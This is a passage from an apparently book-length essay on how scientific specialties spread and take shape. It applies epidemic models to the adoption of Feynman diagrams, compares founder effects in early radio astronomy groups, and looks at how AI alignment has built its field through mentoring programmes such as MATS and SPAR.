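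The estimate of 12 is very uncertain. Bettencourt and colleagues also generated several million sets of parameters and looked at those that matched the data nearly as well as the best one. Across these, R0 for the United States averaged 6.8, with a standard deviation of 2.0. The estimate is uncertain mainly because six years of data are too few to estimate how long people stay active if they stay for decades. Nearly all the adopters were still early in their careers when the counting stopped. We can be confident that R0 was well above 1, because adoption was growing fast, but its exact value depends on a guess about how long the adopters would stay active.

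### Incubators and sceptics

In the SIR model, a susceptible person becomes an adopter at the moment of contact, which is wrong for a technique that took students years to learn. A second model, SEI, adds incubators (the E, for "exposed"), who have met the idea but do not yet use it in print. The fullest model, SEIZ, also adds sceptics, who compete with adopters for susceptible people. A sceptic may turn a susceptible person into another sceptic, or may make them curious, in which case they become an incubator. Incubators become adopters over time, and sooner if they have further contact with adopters.

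Some eminent physicists were sceptical of the diagrams. Julian Schwinger, who had his own method of removing the infinities, later joked that Feynman had "brought computation to the masses", and his students at Harvard made little use of the diagrams in their early work. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Princeton institute, held up Dyson's efforts there for several weeks until Hans Bethe intervened. In Moscow, Lev Landau kept the diagrams out of his seminar and told one interested student that it would be "immoral" to chase such fashions. In an epidemic model of how ideas spread, someone committed to a rival method has the same effect as someone vaccinated against a disease, because neither can be infected.

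The SEIZ model fits best overall. For the United States, its average error per data point is about 1.5 authors, against 2.8 for SIR. The improvement is much smaller for Japan, and for the Soviet Union SEIZ does no better than SEI. SEIZ has 12 adjustable quantities where SIR has seven, so it should fit better even if sceptics didn't matter. The better reason to prefer it is that historians know from letters and interviews that apprenticeship, repeated contact and resistance all took place.

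The fits partly support the idea that repeated contact mattered. The SEI model, which leaves it out, could match the Japanese and Soviet data only with learning times of five to eight months, too short for graduate students who needed years of training before they published. In the SEIZ model, where further contact could speed up learning, fewer than one contact in ten in those two countries turned a susceptible person directly into an adopter. The figure for the United States was 57 percent, which agrees less well with the history. The best American fit also put the average time before people left at 40 years, the longest the researchers had allowed, so its R0 of 18 depends on that limit.

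### Why Japan was fast and the Soviet Union late

Japan had the highest R0 in every model, while the United States and the Soviet Union came out much closer together in two of the three. These are the averages across the parameter sets that fitted well:

| Model | United States | Japan | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIR | 6.8 | 16.9 | 6.1 |
| SEI | 23.2 | 105.4 | 55.9 |
| SEIZ | 15.0 | 65.2 | 25.1 |

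The choice of model changes the American figure more than threefold and the Soviet figure ninefold. Japan's first-place ranking is much more reliable than any number in the table.

The diagrams spread quickly in Japan, even though the country was short of money and basic supplies after the war and its pool of potential users in the SIR fit was less than a third of the American one. Bettencourt and colleagues attribute this speed mainly to organisation. Japanese theorists founded the Elementary Particle Theory Group in 1948, and its informal newsletter carried news of the diagrams. Several of them visited Princeton while Dyson was working there. From 1949 the university system expanded tenfold, so young physicists could start groups in new places and travel between them. But Japanese researchers, among them Sin-Itiro Tomonaga, had also developed similar methods independently, and so had less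 to learn. Both explanations are plausible, and evidence from a single country isn't enough to separate them.

The Soviet Union had plenty of potential recruits, since its number of new physicists was growing about as fast as America's. But the Cold War had ended informal contact between the two countries' physicists a few months before the diagrams appeared. Soviet physicists began to take up the diagrams at a rate comparable with the other countries only after long visits resumed in 1955, with the "Atoms for Peace" programme. This is the closest the study comes to an experiment on the effect of contact, but Landau's opposition coincided with the isolation, which makes their effects hard to separate.

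Once the diagrams had their first users in the Soviet Union, they seem to have spread there roughly as well as in the United States. The delay was in getting those first users, which R0 doesn't measure because it assumes an adopter is already present.

### Where ideas differ from infections

Ideas differ from diseases in several ways, most of which Bettencourt and colleagues discuss. People avoid infection but seek out useful ideas. They write ideas down, so an idea can outlive everyone who held it. They have no immune system that clears out an old technique, and a physicist who has "recovered" by giving up Feynman diagrams can start using them again. Taken literally, the best SIR fit for the Soviet Union means that in 1952 about three-quarters of the relevant physicists had already "recovered", before almost anyone there had used the diagrams.

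The models also assume that everyone in a country is equally likely to meet everyone else, but a physicist at a small college did not have the same chances to meet others as one in Princeton. The number of users can also rise for reasons other than contagion. American graduate enrolment in physics was doubling about every six years, and in the mid-1950s new textbooks and new uses in solid-state physics brought in more users. A good fit to the curve therefore cannot show that the diagrams passed from person to person. The evidence for that comes from Kaiser's reconstruction of who had learned from whom. The models add an estimate of what spread from person to person would require.

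### What alignment researchers can learn at a distance

Much of what alignment researchers use is easier to pass on than a laser. A program includes all its settings, even those its author never thought about, and there are no parts to make, such as a laser's electrodes. A student who downloads the code for an experiment on a small open model can therefore often repeat it the same day. Interpretability researchers also share software packages, such as TransformerLens, that handle the routine work of examining a language model's internals.

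Course material travels too. ARENA is a five-week, full-time course in the practical skills of alignment research. *Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline* describes a part-time version that organisers ran in Sydney and Melbourne, with ARENA's permission, from March to May 2025. Participants spent 14 Saturdays on the course and studied during the week, and 19 of the 21 finished. The teaching assistant worked remotely. Participants did not learn from the text alone, because they also programmed in pairs, with a different partner from their own city each week. The completion rate shows that the course can hold people's attention far from where it was written, but it does not show whether they could then do research.

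Choosing an experiment is also different from repeating one. A researcher has to decide whether a surprising result is a discovery or a bug, which of ten possible projects is worth three months, and when to abandon a project. These decisions may well depend on tacit knowledge, because experienced researchers make them without being able to state a full set of rules. The direct evidence for this in alignment is much weaker than Collins's evidence for lasers, and consists mostly of people's recollections.

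MATS publishes statements by former participants on its home page. Thomas Larsen estimates that he learned more than three times as fast there as he would have alone. At the time, he was studying a branch of mathematical theory because he liked mathematics, and he had no view of his own about what mattered. Robert Krzyzanowski recalls having few relevant skills and little idea how to start. Dan Valentine credits a mentor with advice on direction, access to more models, a large computing budget and introductions to collaborators. Organisations pick such statements because they are flattering, so they can't establish how often the programme works. They do suggest that mentors supply both judgement and access to resources and collaborators. A funder could provide computing time to someone without a mentor, but better documentation will not replace a mentor's judgement.

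A less direct clue comes from MATS (2026), which found that a standard coding test predicted which applicants it admitted. In three successive cohorts, a randomly chosen applicant who passed selection had a higher score than one who did not 70 to 78 percent of the time. Yet among those admitted, the scores had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings. One reading is that coding is the part of the work that people can learn alone, and that mentors value something else.

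That reading may be right, but the result would look much the same if coding mattered a good deal. Nearly everyone admitted had a decent coding score, so the scores varied too little to predict much about the ratings, just as height predicts little among professional basketball players. The ratings are also imprecise. Mentors scored fellows on four qualities, but the four scores mostly rose and fell together, as though mentors had formed one general impression of each fellow. In the three cohorts, which had between 37 and 58 fellows each, all the information in the applications combined explained 8, 34 and 26 percent of the variation in ratings, according to MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery* (2026). A record of publications was the most consistent predictor. This fits the idea of tacit knowledge, since most people who have published research have already worked beside a researcher,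 but it also fits the idea that able people publish more.

### What happens after mentored programmes

MATS is close to a full apprenticeship. Fellows work for 12 weeks with a mentor from a company, institute or university, mostly in shared offices in Berkeley and London. They receive a stipend, housing, a computing budget and a research manager. Over 80 percent of those who apply for an extension of 6 to 12 months get one. By August 2026, MATS had trained 527 researchers. It reports that 80 percent of its alumni work in AI alignment, transparency and security, though in its call for applications for summer 2026 that figure covers only people who finished before 2025. According to the same call, 10 percent have co-founded AI safety start-ups that are still active.

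Those numbers are very high, but as with the Cold Spring Harbor course, some of these people would probably have entered the field anyway. MATS is in a better position than Delbrück was to find out how many. For its summer 2026 cohort, it had about 2,200 applicants, made offers to about 120, and put about 63 more on a waiting list. It could track the people on the waiting list who never got a place, along with the participants, for a few years. Mentors ranked the waitlisted applicants lower, so the comparison would be imperfect, but it would be far more informative than the 80 percent figure.

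MATS (2026) reports a survey of its alumni from the third quarter of 2025, with 123 respondents. Asked how the programme had helped them, 32 named greater research or technical skill, the most common answer. The next most common were a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24), a mentor's reference (21) and one-to-one support from staff (13). Résumés, connections and references together drew 75 mentions, more than twice as many as skill. The respondents chose to take part and were probably the more successful alumni, so the survey is a poor guide to how many people benefit. It is more useful for identifying the benefits, and it suggests that contact with established researchers helps people's careers at least as much as it teaches them research skills.

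Collins found something similar among the laser builders. Of the 12 links through which laboratories learned to build a laser, six grew out of earlier exchanges about other work. Five more depended on people knowing each other, in one case through a man who had been best man at a colleague's wedding. In alignment, Marius Hobbhahn says on MATS's home page that Apollo Research would almost certainly not exist without the programme. He explains that founders have to know and trust each other, and MATS gave them time to find out whether they did.

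SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, is a test of more limited contact. Mentees work remotely and part-time with an experienced mentor on a three-month project, typically for 5 to 20 hours a week. SPAR offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026, and the format is easy to expand. Kairos (2026), which runs SPAR, received 6,000 applications for a later round that year, up from 2,400 six months before, and expected to accept well over 500 people. Delbrück and Luria also worked together largely by letter, and the laser builders telephoned, but they mostly used remote contact to supplement visits.

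Kairos identified about 80 people who had taken full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after its programmes. This total covers all its programmes, including one for organisers of university groups, so it is not a success rate for SPAR. Kairos checked each person by hand and calls the count conservative. The figure is still not comparable to MATS's 80 percent, because MATS fellows work full-time with funding, while many SPAR mentees are students who could not yet take a job. Only a trial that randomly assigned similar applicants to remote or in-person mentoring would show what the shared office adds.

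Kairos, which took over a series of short residential workshops, has come to rate them among the most effective ways of bringing people into the field, especially those who already know about AI safety but have not moved to full-time work. It was hiring workshop staff when it wrote this, so it had a reason to be enthusiastic. If Kairos is right, tacit skill is unlikely to be the reason, because nobody acquires it in a few days. But a workshop can give people the confidence to change career and introduce them to others who have done it.

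The time between first contact and useful work also seems to be getting shorter. Kairos used to estimate one to three years for its most promising participants and now estimates five to nine months. It thinks the main reason is that people feel more urgency. In the SEIZ model, this means they spend less time as incubators. A shorter wait speeds up growth only if these people then stay and teach others, and starting work sooner does not necessarily mean they have learned more.

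Mentors may be the scarcest part of the system. MATS matches about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort. If 80 percent of the fellows remain in the field, each mentor adds roughly one person per cohort, or fewer if some fellows would have joined the field anyway. A mentor who takes part only once does little more than replace themselves, so growth depends on mentors who return and fellows who become mentors. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic mentored at least four of the alumni whose statements appear on MATS's home page. One of them, Nina Panickssery, joined Anthropic after the programme and has since mentored several cohorts at both MATS and SPAR.

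## How founders shape a local group: radio astronomy and alignment

A mentor who teaches a newcomer how to run an experiment also teaches which experiments are worth running. In a new group, the first few members do this for everyone who follows. They choose the problems, the equipment and the next recruits. The group may still work in their way long after they have left, which is known as the founder effect.

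The term "founder effect" comes from population genetics. When a few individuals start a new population, they bring only some of the old population's gene variants, in proportions that depend partly on luck, and their descendants inherit that skewed sample. A rare form of dwarfism with extra fingers is far more common among the Amish of Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, than elsewhere, and geneticists have traced it to one couple who arrived in 1744. The gene is common there because its carriers came early and had many descendants, not because it gave anyone an advantage.

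The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe made a similar argument about organisations in a 1965 essay, "Social Structure and Organizations", where he noted that industries tend to keep the form they had when they arose. In the mid-twentieth century, for example, trades older than the factory still relied more on family workers than newer industries did. Later writers called this imprinting, after the way a newly hatched gosling follows the first moving thing it sees. Stinchcombe thought an old form could survive because it still worked best, because tradition and vested interests protected it, or because no competitor forced a change. If a research group keeps its founders' methods because those methods are still the best available, it matters little who the founders were, since other people would have ended up with the same methods.

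Founders can shape a group through who they happen to be, the questions and habits they bring from earlier work, and the people they recruit.

### Chance, and why friends make it worse

Suppose a tenth of the researchers in a field take a certain approach, and a new group draws its founders from the field at random. The chance that none of n founders takes that approach is 0.9^n, which is 59 percent with five founders and 12 percent with twenty. If a small group does include the approach, it is likely to be overrepresented there. One founder in five is 20 percent of the group, twice the approach's share of the field, and about 8 percent of five-person groups would include two or more such founders.

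These accidents largely cancel out across many groups. The chance that ten groups of five would all miss the approach is about 1 in 200 (0.9^50), so it would almost always survive in at least one.

But founders are not a random sample of their field. Suppose the first founder is drawn at random, and each later one has an even chance of being a friend who shares the first founder's approach, and otherwise comes from the field at random. The chance that nobody takes the minority approach is then 0.9 × 0.95^(n−1), or 73 percent with five founders and 34 percent with twenty. The chance with twenty is about the same as with ten founders chosen at random. Selection can also favour the minority approach, because someone who starts a group to pursue an unusual approach will hire people to work on it. The risk that a field misses an approach is greatest when the founders of every group come from one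 circle of friends, because all the groups then have the same gaps and adding more groups doesn't fill them.

### Three groups with the same equipment

Physicists who had worked on radar during the war founded radio astronomy groups at Cambridge, at Jodrell Bank near Manchester, and in Sydney. Edge (1984), in *Styles of research in three radio astronomy groups*, explained that the three groups make a good comparison because they started from the same few published observations, adapted the same wartime equipment and had much the same training in radio. Both British leaders also had eminent superiors who let them do more or less as they liked.

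David Edge and the sociologist Michael Mulkay had already compared the two British groups in their 1976 book, *Astronomy Transformed*. According to MacKenzie's obituary, *Éloge*, Edge did his doctorate in radio astronomy with the Cambridge group, on one of its surveys, before he moved to the BBC and then to the study of science.

| | Cambridge | Jodrell Bank | Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | Martin Ryle | Bernard Lovell | Joseph Pawsey |
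| Home | University physics department | University physics department | Government radar laboratory |
| Leader's earlier research | The ionosphere, the electrically charged upper atmosphere | Cosmic rays | The ionosphere |
| First main problem | Radio waves from the Sun | Radar echoes from meteors | Radio waves from the Sun |
| Typical instrument | Small, widely spaced aerials joined by cable | A very large steerable dish | A single aerial on a sea cliff, then many specialised designs |
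| Organisation | One close team with a common programme | Several teams sharing a site | Semi-independent teams at about ten field stations |

Lovell's choice of problem shows most clearly how a founder's past can steer a group. Before the war he had studied the tracks of cosmic rays, fast particles from space, and he went to Jodrell Bank hoping to detect showers of them by radar. Chapman, a radio astronomer, tells the story in Physics World. Lovell expected about one echo an hour but got far more. James Stanley Hey, a wartime colleague, suggested that they came from meteors, so Lovell invited Manning Prentice, a solicitor and amateur astronomer, to watch the sky from a deckchair and shout whenever he saw a meteor. The shouts matched the echoes. All three groups knew that meteors reflect radar, but only Lovell had come to the subject by looking for brief trails in the atmosphere.

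Antony Hewish recalled in an interview for Web of Stories that when he joined Ryle's group in 1948, it consisted of Ryle, about three research students and some assistants. Cavendish Astrophysics' *A Brief History of Radio Astronomy in Cambridge* describes the team Ryle then built as tightly knit. Its members made one survey of the sky after another, each with a better instrument. In Sydney, by contrast, Pawsey oversaw separate teams under John Bolton, Bernard Mills, Paul Wild and others, who sometimes competed. None of them had any background in astronomy, according to *The Golden Years of Australian Radio Astronomy*.

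The instruments differed too, but for reasons that had less to do with the founders. Both Sydney and Cambridge used interferometers, which combine radio waves that have travelled by two different paths. As a source moves across the sky, the waves alternately reinforce and cancel each other, and this pattern reveals the source's size and position far more finely than one aerial could. Sullivan (1991), in *Some Highlights of Interferometry in Early Radio Astronomy*, describes how each group did this. The Australians pointed one aerial at the horizon from a cliff above the Pacific, so that it received waves both directly and by reflection from the sea. Ryle joined two separate aerials by cable. Sullivan connects Ryle's design with the Cambridge laboratory's tradition of simple apparatus and elegant experiments, and notes that the group's largest early project cost £175. But Sydney has high cliffs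 facing the sunrise, while Cambridge is flat and far from the sea, so a different physicist at Cambridge would not have built a cliff interferometer either.

The two groups made almost the same discovery with these instruments. In February 1946 the Australians found that the radio bursts from a giant sunspot group came from a region 8 to 13 arcminutes wide, compared with about 30 arcminutes for the whole Sun. In July, during another large sunspot outbreak, Ryle and his colleague Derek Vonberg found that the source was at most 10 arcminutes wide. Both groups also realized in 1946 that measurements at many different spacings could in principle be combined into a full picture of the source, an idea that guided much of the later technical work in the field.

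### Attempts to divide the work

The overlap dismayed Pawsey. The American National Radio Astronomy Observatory's *Coordination of Solar Noise Research and Interferometer Techniques with Cambridge 1948-1949* quotes a letter of September 1946 in which he wrote that he "got rather a shock" on seeing Ryle's paper. Jack Ratcliffe, who ran radio research at Cambridge, answered that the Sun was a big enough subject for several groups and that their methods were very different anyway.

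Pawsey tried again on a visit to Cambridge in 1948, when he found that Graham Smith, one of Ryle's students, seemed to be planning a study of solar bursts much like one by Ruby Payne-Scott in Sydney. He proposed that Smith wait and that Payne-Scott send an outline of her paper. The plan came to nothing. Smith was about to leave solar work for the small, bright radio sources known as "radio stars", and the Cambridge group didn't believe in the kind of burst that Payne-Scott was studying. When an interviewer raised the episode sixty years later, Smith was surprised to learn that there had been a letter about it.

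Sydney also agreed not to observe the Sun at 45 MHz so that Ryle could have that frequency to himself, but in February 1951 Ryle reported that his group had little chance of using it because it lacked staff. An exchange of technical reports was more useful. Each laboratory sent the other its analysis of the errors in measuring a position with two spaced aerials, and Ryle sent back detailed criticism of the Australian analysis.

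Edge and Mulkay found that the two British groups separated more effectively, mostly because each developed techniques that the other lacked. Cambridge surveyed large numbers of radio sources, while Jodrell Bank worked on meteors and later measured the sizes and shapes of individual sources. A group that has spent years on an instrument has good reason to choose problems that suit it and leave its rivals to choose others. So a founder's early decision can keep shaping a group's research even if no one feels loyal to it.

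Where Sydney and Cambridge did compete, the differences between their instruments proved valuable. Both groups measured how the number of radio sources grows as fainter ones are included. If sources fill space evenly, the number brighter than a given level S should be proportional to S^−1.5. The Cambridge survey of 1954 found an exponent of about −3, which meant far too many faint sources, and Ryle announced that the steady-state theory, in which the universe always looks the same, could not explain them. Mills and Bruce Slee in Sydney got −1.65 and blamed errors in the Cambridge catalogue. They were largely right about the errors, because the Cambridge instrument had blended faint sources together and made them seem brighter. Peter Scheuer, at Cambridge, found a way to analyse the records without picking out individual sources, and got −1.8. Later surveys confirmed this figure, which still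 counted against the steady-state theory. If both groups had inherited the same instrument, they would probably have made the same mistake and taken their agreement as confirmation.

### How long Ryle's influence lasted, and Pawsey's

Cambridge seems to be a strong case of imprinting, but Ryle's continued leadership could also explain why the group stayed on course. He chose spaced aerials in 1946, and for the next 25 years the group built increasingly ambitious versions of them, work that won him a share of the 1974 Nobel Prize. Hewish told Web of Stories that Ryle remained head of radio astronomy until he retired in 1982, although he had lost much of his interest in the subject by then, and that this did not help the group's research. Imprinting in Stinchcombe's sense has to last after the founder stops giving instructions.

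Sydney is a better test, because the founding pattern broke there within about fifteen years. Pawsey wanted to keep the small teams, which had brought the laboratory worldwide acclaim. Edward "Taffy" Bowen, the laboratory's chief, thought the future lay in giant telescopes and feared that Lovell would make all the discoveries with his planned dish. Bowen won, and the Parkes telescope opened in 1961 as an observatory whose users had to compete for time. Several leaders of the old teams left amid the struggle over the remaining money. Tradition and vested interests both favored the small teams, but the laboratory had a strong competitor, and Stinchcombe expected old forms to give way under that condition.

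The three groups were also less independent than they look. Ratcliffe supervised Ryle and Lovell during the war, and NRAO records that Pawsey wrote his doctoral thesis under him at Cambridge. Ratcliffe's lectures on the mathematics of waves influenced physicists in both hemispheres. One of Ryle's best inventions, a switch that removes the background glow of the Milky Way, reached Sydney through another of Ratcliffe's students, who had returned to Australia. So when Cambridge and Sydney had the same idea, the cause could have been the problem they were both working on or Ratcliffe's teaching.

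### Why the United States started late

Americans discovered radio waves from space in the 1930s and ended the war with a huge radar programme, yet they took little part in the early postwar discoveries in radio astronomy. In *Open Skies*, Kellermann, Bouton and Brandt (2020) attribute this partly to where the radar experts went. The main American radar laboratory, at MIT, closed at the end of 1945. Its leading physicists moved to atomic physics and particle accelerators, which had enormous prestige after the atomic bomb and seemingly unlimited funding. Bowen, the laboratory's liaison with British radar, went to Sydney. Australia could not compete in nuclear physics and put its effort into radio astronomy instead. The United States therefore had plenty of people who could have founded radio astronomy groups, but most of them chose fields they found more attractive.

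Military funding also affected what the remaining groups could observe. The armed forces wanted to develop wavelengths of a few centimetres, where receivers were less sensitive and aerials cost more. The British and Australians worked at wavelengths of several metres, where many sources are bright and cheap surplus equipment was good enough. In 1951 the Naval Research Laboratory in Washington put up the largest dish in the world, 50 feet across. Graham Smith joked that it had cost more than any other radio telescope and could detect nothing but the Sun and the Moon. The laboratory later used it to study several planets and other sources, but these results excited astronomers less than the distant radio galaxies did.

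Cohen (2010), in a review of Sullivan's history *Cosmic Noise*, reports a similar explanation: the military pushed towards high frequencies, and American optical astronomers were reluctant to take radio work seriously. Neither cause has much to do with the founders' personalities. A funder can shape a group as much as its first members do.

Harvard shows how much a local group depended on what its founders did after a discovery. In 1951 Harold Ewen and Edward Purcell were the first to detect the radio signal of hydrogen gas, at a wavelength of 21 centimetres. Purcell then continued his research on magnetic resonance, and Ewen started a business selling receivers. Dutch and Australian groups used the signal to map the Milky Way. The astronomer Bart Bok built a graduate programme around the signal at Harvard. The programme suffered when he left for Australia, but several of his students went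 on to lead the National Radio Astronomy Observatory (NRAO).

Kellermann and colleagues wonder whether the Americans were really behind or exaggerated the gap to get more money. The United States had good work spread over many modest programmes, while Britain and Australia concentrated theirs in one or two laboratories. *Early years of Radio Astronomy in the U.S* (2005), however, describes American radio astronomy as languishing for a decade after the war. Both accounts could be true, since ten small groups can produce sound results even if none of them can train a generation of students or build a major instrument.

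### The same diagrams in different departments

In radio astronomy, the founders' influence is hard to separate from that of their sites and equipment. David Kaiser's history of Feynman diagrams, *Drawing Theories Apart*, avoids some of this difficulty because theoretical physicists needed only paper. It compares the diagrams in the papers and dissertations of young physicists at different American universities. In the 1950s they all had Dyson's published rules, but they drew the diagrams differently and used them for different purposes. At Columbia, Norman Kroll's students followed the rules closely, and each line stood for a precise term in a calculation. Students at Rochester paid less attention to the rules. Geoffrey Chew's group at Berkeley kept drawing the diagrams but almost entirely abandoned the theory from which Dyson had derived the rules.

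Kaiser's explanation is that students learned the diagrams from a particular adviser, for the problems that adviser cared about. This fits the evidence that physicists rarely learned them from articles alone. But the departments also differed in other ways. Berkeley had one of the world's most powerful accelerators, which produced a stream of new particles that Dyson's methods handled badly, so Chew's students would have had some reason to depart from those methods under any adviser. The finding is still important for anyone who hopes to spread a specialty by distributing texts, because departments that shared a textbook still used the diagrams differently.

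### Alignment's first communities

Alignment had few founders, and many of them knew each other. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* traces the field to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and to Nick Bostrom at Oxford. Many of today's prominent researchers say that Yudkowsky's essays, or his long Harry Potter story, led them into it. They brought an interest in ideal rational agents and a habit of publishing in online forums. Much of the early money came from donors close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Transformer reports that such donors still dominate AI safety funding. Its own main funder is Coefficient Giving, the largest of these donors, so it had little reason to exaggerate their dominance.

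Some recruitment in alignment works much like the example of the founder who picks friends. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had just chosen members for a new team, told Transformer that it is "so much easier" to take someone he already knows than to vet a stranger. Members of the Alignment Forum, a selective website for research discussion, admit people whose posts they have come to trust, and a job in alignment is not enough. *Now what why field builders need more skin in the game*, an essay on LessWrong, illustrates a common line of thought among people who try to enlarge the field with an imagined newcomer who hopes to double their impact by bringing in "two other people like me". The essay objects that if everyone did this, nobody would be left to do the research. Recruiting people like oneself would also reproduce whatever the newcomer happened to believe.

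Reading lists spread the founders' choices further than personal contact could. In 2021 effective altruists in Cambridge, England, began running AGI Safety Fundamentals, a discussion course with readings chosen by the researcher Richard Ngo. Student groups at Harvard, MIT and elsewhere then used or adapted it for their own introductory courses. If a syllabus leaves out an approach, all the clubs that rely on it will miss that approach, which probably wouldn't happen if each club chose its readings independently. But a syllabus is easier to correct than a founder. BlueDot Impact, the organisation that grew out of the course, has since rewritten it, and clubs that use the current version get the changes at once.

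Even so, clubs with the same sources can differ. *Are we cooked?* is a Carnegie Mellon student's account of a March 2026 workshop run by the Harvard and MIT groups. The student wrote that the Carnegie AI Safety Initiative hardly discussed catastrophe in the next few years, because people at the university had little taste for such talk, whereas it came up constantly at the workshop. Many participants expected superintelligence within two to six years and thought company laboratories were the best place to work on the problem. Only one of the speakers came from a university. The student left more convinced that AI might soon automate research, but still wanted a doctorate and still favoured strict regulation. This is only one person's account, but it suggests that the host university shaped the club and that the wider network then moved one member partway toward its own views.

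### A study of the field's culture

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, *First Monday*, 2024) makes the most detailed academic argument that alignment's first communities shaped the field. An epistemic culture is the set of practices through which a group decides what counts as knowledge. Ahmed and colleagues examined four places where they thought AI safety's culture was visible: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. They concluded that several overlapping communities, drawn together by effective altruism and a concern with human extinction, had merged into one. Its efforts to recruit people and to produce knowledge strengthened each other, and its members carried its ideas into companies, universities and government.

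The paper opens with an imagined student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and takes a job at an AI company. Ahmed and colleagues say this approximates a real path, and many careers resemble it. But describing the path can't show how many people in the field followed it, or whether those who entered another way think differently.

Their choice of cases also limits the argument. They set out to describe one community in depth and left out others, such as AI ethics researchers who focus on present harms. But a young specialty normally recruits people and produces knowledge in the same places, as the phage group did at Cold Spring Harbor every summer. Showing that AI safety's culture is unusual, or that effective altruism made it so, would require studying a comparable field with different founders.

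The paper met little direct criticism on LessWrong, the forum whose culture it describes. One reader found the abstract hard to follow and could not identify the main finding, the person who posted the paper said they had not written it, and another comment was about formatting. The reception was friendlier elsewhere. The paper appeared in a special issue on power in the AI industry, which its editors and contributors discussed in Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, and a later article, Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, builds on the paper's account of the field. Neither response tests whether that account is correct.

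In the philosophy paper *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that researchers and organisations often define the field by catastrophic risks from future systems, which pushes work on bias, misinformation and privacy to the margins. The simplest definition would include any research meant to prevent or reduce harm from AI, and they think this would serve the field better. The narrower definition is what one would expect if the founders' concerns had stuck. It may also be useful, because people who worry about a neglected danger have reason to want a name for work on it.

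### How fast the influence fades

A founder's influence weakens as new people join, at a speed that depends on who chooses them. Suppose a group's founders all hold a view that a tenth of the wider field holds, and half the members are replaced each year. If the newcomers are a random sample of the field, about 16 percent of the group holds the view after four years. If members instead recruit four-fifths of the newcomers, who share the group's current mix of views, and the rest come from the field at large, 69 percent still hold it after four years, though hardly any of the founders remain. High turnover, as in a student club, therefore doesn't erase the founders' influence if members choose their own successors.

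Alignment as a whole has gained many newcomers. Applications to MATS grew about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer. The dataset of the field's history shows that work on foundations and strategy, the founders' speciality, has shrunk to a small share of the field. MIRI itself announced in 2024 that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. Most of the original founder effect on the field's choice of problems and methods has gone.

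The founders' influence has lasted longer in funding and location. The San Francisco Bay Area and London are still the main centres, and donors linked to effective altruism fund many of the programmes through which newcomers enter the field, including MATS and ARENA. New funders have come in, but not always independently of these donors. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, a grant programme launched in 2025, has partners that include Canada's AI safety institute and Amazon Web Services. But when the American National Science Foundation opened a programme on safe learning systems in 2023, part of the money came from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving).

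New founder effects can also replace old ones. Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out a neural network's computations piece by piece, became very popular with newcomers in the 2020s. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, called the surge misguided and blamed "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". The publication Transformer also quotes the interpretability researchers Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe on more ordinary reasons for its appeal: students need advisers, funders need people to fund, and there is free pizza. But Google DeepMind, a leading laboratory, later cut back some of its work in the area, so the fashion has not become an imprint.

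### Founders or the problem itself

People with no link to a field's founders may still arrive at the same ideas by thinking about the same problem. In a 1960 essay, forty years before MIRI existed, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that increasingly capable machines could come to dominate people. So concern about losing control of AI did not depend on effective altruism, although the movement may explain why this concern attracted so much money and so many students after 2010.

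Interpretability is a more recent example. Researchers in natural language processing, the older study of how computers handle language, complain that newcomers from AI safety keep reinventing their methods. Some of the newcomers may have picked up more from the older field than they acknowledged. But to the extent that they did reinvent the methods, the problem must have led both communities to the same techniques. The founders instead influenced where the newcomers published, whom they cited and what they called their work.

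Radio astronomy suggests a better way to test whether founders matter, which is to compare groups that face the same problem with the same equipment but have different founders. If founders matter, the groups should differ, and the difference should remain after the founders leave. Three groups are too few to settle this, particularly when their leaders had Ratcliffe in common. Historians could add other early groups listed in a presentation from CSIRO, the Australian agency that ran the Sydney laboratory. Astronomers started some of these, and others began in electrical engineering departments.

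For alignment, much of the necessary material already exists. *Whose Safety?* separated conference papers with a traceable link to a dedicated safety organisation or funder from the much larger number without one. If both sets address the same problems in the same proportions, the founders' networks probably have little influence now on what people study. If they differ, the next step would be to compare researchers at the same university, with the same computing resources, who entered the field by different routes. Citations would also help, since an unaffiliated researcher who took up a problem after reading MIRI's or Anthropic's papers did not arrive at it independently.

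## How a new specialty gains acceptance in universities

Researchers who take up alignment without any link to its founders still need colleagues who accept it as proper research. Conferences have to publish their papers, hiring committees have to count those papers in their favor, and departments have to let students write theses on alignment. Sociologists call this acceptance legitimacy.

*Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995) defines legitimacy as a general perception that someone's actions are desirable, proper or appropriate by the norms and beliefs of a society. It distinguishes three forms. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on the audience's self-interest, moral legitimacy on its approval, and cognitive legitimacy on the activity being so familiar that people take it for granted. A university might host a new group because it brings in grants, because its work could prevent harm, or because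 every good university seems to have one.

Suchman later agreed to drop the word "desirable". *Organizational Legitimacy*, a chapter he co-wrote (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016), explains that the word invites confusion with status and reputation. A physics department can accept a specialty as proper physics and still rank it below all the others. The chapter also separates organisations that people accept without thinking from those they have examined and found proper, and describes the first kind as more secure. Hardly anyone asks why a university needs astronomers, but researchers in a new specialty should expect to be asked why it needs them.

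A group working in a new specialty can win over one audience and not another. Researchers in neighbouring fields control journals and invitations, and they advise on appointments. Administrators control posts, buildings and degrees. The public influences governments and donors, and some of its younger members become students. In the early 1950s, for example, Cambridge and Manchester housed large radio astronomy groups in their physics departments while many astronomers took little interest in them.

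### Specialties as movements

Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, used research on social movements to explain how new lines of work win acceptance. They define a scientific/intellectual movement as a collective effort to pursue a research programme against resistance from other researchers. The resistance is essential, because people who extend accepted methods to a new problem don't need a movement. Such movements are temporary. They are also political, even when they don't involve government, because their members want posts, money and attention to be distributed differently.

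The theory consists of four propositions:

- A movement is more likely to emerge when high-status researchers have complaints about the main tendencies in their field.
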